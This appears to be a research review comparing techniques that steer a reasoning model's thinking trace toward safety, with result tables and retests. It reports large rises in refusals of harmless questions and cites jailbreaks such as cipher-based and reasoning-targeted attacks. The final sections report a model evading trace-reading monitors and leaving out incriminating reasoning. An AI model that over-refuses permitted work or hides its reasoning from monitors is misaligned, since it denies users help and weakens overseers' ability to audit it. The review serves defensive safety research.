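SafePath starts the model's reasoning trace with "Let's think about safety first". If a user asks how to kill a program, the model may then reason that "kill" only means closing it, and answer normally after a little extra reasoning. But the opening may also lead the model to focus on the word "kill" and refuse.

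Suppose a model using SafeRemind has just written a line of reasoning about closing a frozen program. If the next line has a 95% probability of starting with "First" and a 5% probability of starting with "To", the entropy is 0.20 and SafeRemind inserts the long reminder. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the entropy is 0.67 and no reminder is inserted. The request is equally harmless in both cases.

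With SafeThink, the guard might score the same line 0.8. The system would then insert nothing, and the model would give the same answer as it would without protection. But a guard that reacts to the word "kill" might score the line −0.2, and the system would then insert a safety reminder here too.

Real models show similar behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked the 8B DeepSeek model for a good way of "stealing the show" on stage. After Thinking Intervention's opening sentence, the model rejected plagiarism in its reasoning trace and offered only general help in its answer. With ReasoningGuard, it hesitated over the request but worked out what the idiom meant, then gave useful advice about confidence and practice.

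### The results side by side

The table shows each measure without the method and then with it. Only the first three rows are directly comparable, because benchmarks, judges and definitions of harm differ between research groups.

| Method | Tested by | Model | Harmful results | Harmless questions refused | Mathematics accuracy | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Intervention | Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 46.4% → 10.1% | 2% → 50% | 92.9% → 83.6% | 3% more time per token |
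| SafePath, zero-shot | Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 46.4% → 17.8% | 2% → 14% | 92.9% → 90.0% | 2% more time per token |
| ReasoningGuard | Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 46.4% → 4.6% | 2% → 36% | 92.9% → 84.5% | 5% more time per token |
| SafeRemind | Kim and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.0% → 9.5% | 4.4% → 19.2% | 88.4% → 86.2% | – |
| SafeThink | Ghosal and colleagues | Average of several image-and-text models | 44.0% → 5.3% | – | 63.5% → 63.5% | About 4% more time per reply |

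The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues, who tested their own method against two rival methods. They wrote their own version of Thinking Intervention because no official code was available. Their harm figure is an average over six tests. Five of these count an answer as harmful only if GPT-4o rated it 5 out of 5. In the sixth, a separate model judges whether the answer fulfils the request.

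The papers also do not fully account for the extra computation. Kim and colleagues say that SafeRemind adds no overhead because it uses probabilities the model has already computed, but the model still has to process the reminder and whatever it writes in response. Ghosal and colleagues timed replies to jailbreak prompts, where a refusal can save time. Their main results show nearly unchanged accuracy on MathVista but give no over-refusal rate, so they do not show how often SafeThink refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

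#### How ReasoningGuard's refusals were scored

Wang and colleagues describe ReasoningGuard as avoiding exaggerated safety, but in their own test it raised the 7B model's full refusals of harmless questions from 2% to 36%. Full refusals also rose from 0% to 8% on the 14B model and from 0% to 6% on the 32B model, more than with either fixed sentence. All the percentages in this test are even numbers, which suggests that the researchers used only about 50 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

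Their main measure of over-refusal, an F1 score, hides part of the problem. The published figures match the formula

F1 = 2C / (2C + R + U)

where C is the share of harmless questions that the model fully answers, R the share that it fully refuses, and U the share of harmful questions that it fully answers. Partial refusals do not appear in the formula at all. In the traces of the 14B model with ReasoningGuard, C was 32% and both R and U were 0%, which gives a perfect F1 score of 1.00. Yet 68% of the traces for harmless questions contained a partial refusal. The final answers were much better, with 90% fully helpful and 2% partly refusing, but the score would have looked good either way.

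#### A clean trace and a harmful answer

These methods rely on safer reasoning traces leading to safer answers. On average they do, but some attacks produce harmful answers despite safer traces. With Thinking Intervention, none of the 7B model's traces received the highest harm rating under Mousetrap, a jailbreak that disguises requests with a cipher, but 34% of its answers did. With ReasoningGuard, the figure for answers was 12%.

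ReasoningGuard has a similar weakness against AutoRAN, an attack aimed at the reasoning process. On SorryBench, the 14B model complied with 84.1% of these requests without protection and 70.5% under ReasoningGuard. Yet the judge found compliance in only 11.4% of the unprotected traces and none of the protected ones. A trace may therefore look harmless because it only sketches an answer, and the harmful detail comes afterwards. An operator who steers the trace still has reason to check the answer. Wang and colleagues added Llama Guard 3 to ReasoningGuard as an output filter, which lowered the 7B model's average compliance with plain harmful requests from 7.8% to 6.8%. The filter alone lowered it from 59.2% to 32.3%.

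### Training on corrected traces

The opposite mismatch, a harmful trace followed by a safe answer, is also common. In the traces Kim and colleagues labelled, 39% of the paragraphs before safe answers were harmful, meaning the model explored or encouraged the harmful request. Training that rewards only safe answers puts little pressure on the model to stop writing such paragraphs.

*Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention* (ICLR 2026) addresses this problem by training on the reasoning trace itself. The paper starts from evidence that harmful reasoning can persist even when the final answer looks safe. Its method, Intervened Preference Optimization (IPO), finds a step in an unsafe trace where the model moves towards complying and replaces that step with a safety reminder. The model then continues from the corrected step.

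Replacing an unsafe step in the model's reasoning produces two continuations of the same beginning, one unsafe and one corrected. Training on this pair makes the model more likely to write the corrected version and less likely to write the unsafe one. Because the two versions are identical up to the replaced step, the training targets the point where the reasoning went wrong. Collecting only good traces would be less precise, and it may yield few useful examples if the model rarely corrects itself.

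*SafeChain*, which also supplied the ZeroThink rule, includes a dataset built in that simpler way. As Kim and colleagues describe it, a 70B DeepSeek model wrote five responses to each of 50,000 prompts, and Llama Guard 3 checked them. The dataset includes only prompts for which all five responses were safe, which left 40,000 examples. In Kim and colleagues' tests, training the 7B model on this dataset raised its share of safe answers on JailbreakBench from 53% to 74%, compared with 90% for SafeRemind. But the training slightly reduced refusals of harmless questions, from 4.4% to 4.0%, whereas SafeRemind raised them.

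Training does not always prevent false refusals. Wang and colleagues also tested RealSafe-R1, a set of DeepSeek models that other researchers had trained on safe reasoning. The 7B version gave harmful answers only 7.7% of the time on average, but it fully refused 40% of harmless questions.

SafePath allows a closer comparison because it also has a version trained to write the safety phrase itself. On the 7B model, training worked slightly better than insertion, with 14.5% harmful answers against 17.8%. On the 8B model, training gave 41.8%, the same as no defence, while insertion gave 31.0%. The trained 8B model's traces in response to plain harmful requests were almost perfectly safe, with none rated 5, but they did not keep its answers safe, and 40% of those were rated 5, compared with 22% before training.

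Safety training changes the model's weights, so nobody has to monitor or edit its reasoning trace while it runs. Inserted text and decoding rules are easier to adjust or switch off than training. For instance, an operator could use SafeRemind for a public chat service and turn it off for a team of chemists without keeping two versions of the model.

### Who can steer a trace

Whoever applies these methods must be able to read and write the trace while the model is running. The exact requirements vary:

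- Thinking Intervention and zero-shot SafePath need control over the first words of the trace.
- SafeRemind needs the next-token probabilities at each line break and the ability to insert text there.
- ReasoningGuard also needs the attention weights inside the network.
- SafeThink needs a guard model and the ability to discard a step and generate it again.

Kim and colleagues note that the model's provider usually runs such defences and has full access to the model. A business that uses someone else's model over the internet may have much less. Wang and colleagues point out that early commercial reasoning models hid their traces, while later services have shown them to users. To use these defences, a customer must be able to add text before the model finishes thinking, as well as see the trace. A customer without that access can still put a safety reminder in the prompt, but when Kim and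 colleagues compared positions for the reminder, this worsened the model's responses to harmless requests and its mathematics more than SafeRemind did.

Write access to the reasoning trace can also make a model less safe. When Wang and colleagues inserted a one-sentence instruction to disregard safety into the 8B model's trace, the average harm rating of its answers rose from 2.60 to 3.04. Providers therefore have good reason not to let ordinary users edit the trace, even though some would use that access to add protection. Providers of open-weight models cannot prevent users from editing it.

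## Does steering the reasoning improve judgement or only increase refusals?

Steering a model's reasoning can reduce harmful replies in two ways. The model may get better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, or it may refuse more of both. Ri and colleagues tried to separate these effects in four open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B.

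The evaluation used 2,500 harmful prompts, of which 2,000 were jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 500 were expert-written attacks from FORTRESS about national security and public safety. It also used 2,885 harmless prompts from three collections that test for unnecessary refusals. Four guard models labelled each final answer as a refusal or compliance, and the published rates are averages of their labels.

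### Predicting a refusal from the first token

The researchers first asked how early they could predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to make this prediction from the network's internal state at the first token of the thinking trace. They scored the probe only on prompts it had not seen in training.

The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen refusal scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant reply, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three refusals score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two compliant replies score 0.5 and 0.2, the refusal scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

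The probe reached 0.84 to 0.95. Its yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and compliant replies weighted equally. A second probe, given only the first word of the trace, did little better than guessing. The signal is therefore in the model's internal state. It appears late in the prompt and rises sharply just before the model starts to write.

The same pattern appears outside safety. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would call a software tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer fixed before the model starts to reason.

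An early signal is not necessarily a fault. Ri and colleagues point out that some prompts are so clear that they need no deliberation. They also cite work on reasoning problems in which early answers were much harder to predict for difficult questions. Because the probe makes errors, the trace may also matter, so the researchers tested its influence directly.

### How much does the trace change?

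For each prompt, they sampled eight traces and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. From every cut they generated eight final answers. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, the disagreement among them is

4q(1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. If each answer were a coin flip, the average would be 0.875. The measured average was below 0.2 at the first cut for every model, and it fell further as the traces grew longer. An average of 0.2 could still mean that 23% of the cut traces led to coin-flip answers while the rest led to unanimous ones, so outcomes were mostly but not entirely fixed at that point.

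The measure can also miss a complete reversal in outcome. If all eight answers were refusals at the 20% cut and all eight complied at the end, disagreement would be zero both times. In other tests in the paper, turning thinking on changed the usual outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Thinking tended to make Qwen, Olmo and Phi comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS moved towards refusal on both. No model improved on both sets. Forcing the models to continue past the point where they would have stopped made little further difference.

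#### Do changes of mind matter?

A trace may still look as if the model is weighing the request. To test whether this apparent weighing affects the answer, Ri and colleagues sampled four traces for each of 500 prompts and had three commercial models label every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. For each swing from one side to the other, they generated 100 answers from the trace as it stood before the swing and 100 from the trace as it stood after.

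Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a swing. Of the swings, 71% to 92% had no statistically significant effect on the share of refusals. About three quarters of swings happened when at least 95% of answers already fell on one side. When a swing did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested.

These figures may understate the value of thinking. With 100 answers on each side, a rise in refusals from 50% to 60% would not be statistically significant on an ordinary test. The method also counts only reversals, so it can miss sound reasoning that works out steadily why a frightening word is harmless in context. The labels are somewhat uncertain too, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences.

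*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. In the four models it tested, the reasoning usually either stayed safe throughout, which the paper likens to a rubber stamp, or became harmful and stayed harmful.

### Retesting the steering methods

If a model's reasoning mostly follows its opening thoughts, inserted safety text could push it towards refusal without helping it judge the request better. Ri and colleagues tested this with the untrained version of SafePath, SafeRemind, and periodic self-reflection. Periodic self-reflection prompts the model every 32 tokens to check whether its text is harmful, and discards those tokens if the answer is yes.

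Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the over-refusal rate.

| Model | No method | Self-reflection | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 86.9% / 6.1% | 80.8% / 11.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 38.0% / 43.5% | 32.5% / 44.9% | 30.7% / 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 31.9% / 71.9% |
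| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 29.8% / 42.7% | 21.3% / 49.2% | 22.5% / 48.8% |

No method reduced both harmful compliance and refusals of harmless prompts on any model. SafePath more than halved harmful compliance on Olmo but more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts. All three methods led Phi to refuse about 70% of harmless prompts.

This does not mean that the extra refusals were indiscriminate. A useful comparison is a system that ignores the request and refuses a random share r of the replies in which the model would have complied. If the attack success rate falls from A to A′, then r = 1 − A′/A, and an original over-refusal rate of O would rise to

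O + r(1 − O)

For SafePath on Olmo, r is 1 − 30.7/70.6, or about 57%. Random refusal at that rate would raise over-refusal to 65.7%, well above the measured 49.1%.

| Model | Over-refusal before | With SafePath | With random refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0% | 13.5% | 26.2% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 21.2% | 49.1% | 65.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 38.5% | 71.9% | 58.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.9% | 48.8% | 53.2% |

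On Qwen and Olmo, SafePath's extra refusals fell more heavily on harmful prompts than chance would predict, but on Phi it did worse than random refusal. The other two methods also did better than random refusal on Olmo and worse on Phi. Doing better than random refusal doesn't show that judgement improved, however, because a model that already had some ability to rank requests by danger would achieve it just by becoming more cautious.

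The sentence-level test also shows no sign of better deliberation. With SafePath, the average number of swings in an Olmo trace fell from 1.43 to 0.56, and the number that significantly affected the answer fell from 0.19 to 0.03. The rise in false refusals makes it unlikely that there were fewer swings because the model reached the right answer sooner.

#### Training has similar costs

Ri and colleagues also tested six training methods, and again none improved both rates on any of the four models. ThinkSafe, which trains a model on its own safe traces, cut Qwen's attack success from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. RAPO, which rewards a model for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk, cut Olmo's attack success to 17.7% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.9%. Random refusal would have raised over-refusal to about 80%, so RAPO was fairly selective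 on this model.

Training could also make a model refuse less. Training GPT-OSS on STAR-1's 1,000 examples of safety reasoning reduced over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8% but raised attack success from 26.5% to 71.7%. Achieving the same over-refusal rate by answering a random share of the prompts the model used to refuse would have raised attack success to 75.8%, so the training barely improved the model's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers kept each method's settings the same across models, and settings developed for one model family may work poorly for another. R1-ACT, another training method, made both rates worse on three of the four models.

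The effect on deliberation depended on whether models were trained on their own traces or on traces from elsewhere. Training on their own traces left the early signal as easy for the probe to detect and made meaningful swings rarer. Training on traces from elsewhere weakened the early signal, lowering the probe's AUROC by 0.11, and mostly preserved the number of meaningful swings. Even the models trained on traces from elsewhere did not consistently make fewer errors of both kinds.

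### Why the original results look better

The retest used harder prompts, which explains much of the gap between its results and those reported by the methods' developers. Without any defence, Qwen3-8B complied with 11.9% of AdvBench requests but 85.7% of those from WildJailbreak. GPT-OSS refused 7.9% of harmless questions on XSTest and 58.1% on OR-Bench. Ri and colleagues chose hard sets because the strongest models had little room to improve on several of the easier ones.

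Kim and colleagues also tested SafeRemind on easier sets, including AdvBench and XSTest. With SafeRemind, the 7B DeepSeek model refused 19.2% of harmless XSTest questions. If it had instead refused at random, often enough to match SafeRemind's effect on JailbreakBench, it would have refused about 80% of them. SafeRemind can evidently be quite selective when harmful requests are plain, though it still causes false refusals. Kim and colleagues say the method avoids sensitive topics, and they give the question "What kind of drug is crack?" as one example.

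The judges also measured different things. Kim and colleagues mainly used Llama Guard, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, whereas the retest's guards checked whether the model refused. If a jailbreak asks for a story and the model writes one with no dangerous detail, Llama Guard may classify the reply as safe, but the retest counts it as a successful attack.

The retest also used a slightly different version of SafeRemind. It replaced the single long reminder with a two-sentence one, used up to three times, and triggered it when entropy dropped suddenly relative to the ten preceding tokens rather than at a fixed threshold. The shorter wording may partly explain the weak result on Qwen. The retest of SafePath kept the original phrase and position, so its results are more directly informative about the original method.

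*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) concentrated on a trained version that the retest left out. On the 8B DeepSeek model, this version reduced harmful replies to StrongReject from 37.3% to 0%. It wrote its safety phrase an average of 0.22 times per mathematics problem, 1.71 times per StrongReject request and more than eight times per PAIR jailbreak, so the phrase appeared mostly where it was needed. Even so, 26.3% of the PAIR attacks succeeded. The main comparison covers harmful requests, general knowledge, mathematics and programming, but not harmless questions that sound dangerous.

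A combined score can hide the same problem. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that its average error on Qwen3-8B fell from 19.57% to 4.50%. That average gives equal weight to three sets of harmful prompts and one set of harmless prompts, XSTest, so over-refusal accounts for only a quarter of the score. An average of 4.50% means the over-refusal rate on XSTest was at most 18%, far below the 44.6% in the retest on harder prompts.

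The retest did not include ReasoningGuard or SafeThink, and its largest model had 20 billion parameters. ReasoningGuard's developers had already measured a large rise in false refusals on one model, but nobody has yet shown how SafeThink affects harmless questions of this kind. Much larger models may behave differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles unsafe requests better than its predecessor and also refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI is describing its own product and gives no figures, but the claim suggests that the trade-off in the retest may not hold for every model.

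### Does early fixing favour early steering?

Ghosal and colleagues succeeded by correcting only the first one to three reasoning steps, which fits the retest's finding that outcomes are mostly fixed after 20% of the trace. Three steps are 20% of a 15-step trace. If later text tends to follow the opening, correcting the opening should also affect the answer.

Steering can also change the outcome that the early signal predicts. A probe of Olmo's internal state can predict its usual answer from the first token of the trace, but SafePath's short phrase still cut harmful compliance by 40 percentage points.

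This is better evidence for SafeThink's timing than for its judgement. A well-placed phrase could redirect the trace simply because the model continues in whatever tone the phrase sets. On Ghosal and colleagues' image-and-text models, SafePath's phrase reduced average attack success only from 44.0% to 31.8%, compared with 5.3% for SafeThink. They have one good reason to expect SafeThink to cause fewer false refusals than SafePath, since it leaves harmless reasoning alone when its guard doesn't flag it. But the hard harmless prompts in the retest might also mislead a guard.

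The evidence also does not show that later steering would fail. Ghosal and colleagues varied how many of the first steps they could correct, but did not report a version that corrected only later steps. Kim and colleagues found that a reminder placed after the whole reasoning trace protected almost as well as one inside it.

If the safety decision is fixed early, that could equally support intervening before the reasoning trace, as PreSafe does by training the model to make its safety decision first. Chen and colleagues report a better balance than other training methods, but acknowledge that their models still refuse a significant share of harmless requests in some settings. Moving the decision earlier does not by itself make it more accurate.

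### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) describe what looks like the opposite pattern. They also trained a probe to detect refusals, and tracked its score from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace. In several poorly protected models, the score for harmful prompts rose and then stayed about as high as in safer models. It fell sharply only over the last few tokens, where the model closes its trace, and the model then complied. They call this drop the refusal cliff, and conclude that such models identify harmful prompts and intend to refuse, but lose that intention just before answering.

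They traced much of the drop to a small number of attention heads that lower the refusal score. Switching off 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%, which is stronger evidence of the heads' role than a correlation would be. They also picked the 700 training examples with the largest drops from a set of 40,000. Training on these alone reduced attack success on JailbreakBench from 32.0% to 5.0% for the 8B DeepSeek model, while scores on two general knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed. Neither test gives a model much reason to refuse, so, as with many of the steering results, it is unclear whether the repaired models became better at recognising harm or just refuse more.

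#### Can both accounts be right?

The two probes may be measuring different things. Yin and colleagues trained theirs on refusals of AdvBench requests and ordinary answers from everyday conversations in UltraChat. These examples differ in subject as well as in whether the request was refused, so the probe may partly detect dangerous topics. Ri and colleagues trained theirs to separate refused prompts from answered ones across both harmful and harmless sets. A model could recognise danger throughout its trace even if it was likely to comply from the start.

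Another measurement by Ri and colleagues fits this explanation. They compared the average internal state in traces that ended in refusal, μ(R), with the average in traces that ended in compliance, μ(C):

J = ‖μ(R) − μ(C)‖² / V

where V is the variance within the two groups. A high J means that the groups are easy to tell apart. In all nine models they examined, J was high at the first token, low through the middle of the trace and high again at the end. If the model registers danger in both groups while it thinks, they would look alike in the middle. They would separate again at the close, when the refusal score collapses in the group that complies.

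The choice of models also matters, because half the models in the main retest come from the Phi and Qwen3-Thinking families, in which Yin and colleagues saw little or no cliff. Both groups examined the 8B DeepSeek model, but Ri and colleagues measured only J on it and did not run their tests of repeated answers.

The studies partly agree on behaviour. The model refused more often when Yin and colleagues cut the trace short and forced an answer. In the retest, more thinking tended to increase compliance in three of the four models. Some refusals seem to disappear during the trace, even if most outcomes are settled early.

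Cutting traces at more points would not fully resolve the question, because researchers must close the trace to force an answer, and the cliff occurs at the closing tokens. A cut at 20% could therefore trigger the suppression immediately and make it look as if the model had been going to comply all along. A better test would cut the shared DeepSeek model's traces at many points and generate answers with the suppressing heads switched on and then off. If switching them off restored refusals of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, the cliff would be a real loss of good judgement. If refusals rose equally on both, the heads would seem to suppress refusals in general.

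If models do lose sound refusals at the end of the reasoning trace, an operator should protect the first words of the answer, where SafeDecoding was designed to act, but a correction near the start of the trace would help more if compliance is already settled there.

### Is the visible trace a dependable place to act?

SafeThink can intervene only after its guard detects signs of danger in the reasoning trace. SafePath inserts its phrase regardless of what the trace contains, but it does depend on the trace influencing the answer. Relying on the trace to show signs of danger is more fragile than relying on it to influence the answer.

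OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some adversarial tests, it avoided detection by monitors that read the trace. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no evidence that Astra encodes hidden reasoning in innocent-looking text. It still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model other than reading its trace.

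Those tests concern a model hiding its own behaviour, whereas SafeThink deals mainly with harmful requests from users. A jailbroken model may have no reason to hide anything. The result still matters for a guard that reads the trace, because it shows that the absence of suspicious text becomes weaker evidence of safety as models gain control over what they write.

The trace can also be misleading about an intervention. Esakkiraja and colleagues tried to reverse models' decisions about using tools by changing the models' internal states, and succeeded in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. When a decision flipped, the reasoning often justified the new choice instead of arguing against it. An operator who steers a model and then finds a sensible safety argument in its trace therefore cannot assume that the argument caused the refusal. Sampling repeated answers from altered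 traces, as in the retest, is a better check.

Future models may put less of their reasoning into text. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before each token. Several safety experts told the magazine that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on keeping reasoning open to monitoring. Without a written trace, SafePath and SafeThink would have nowhere to insert their phrases. A decoding rule could still act on the answer, because the model would have to produce it as text.
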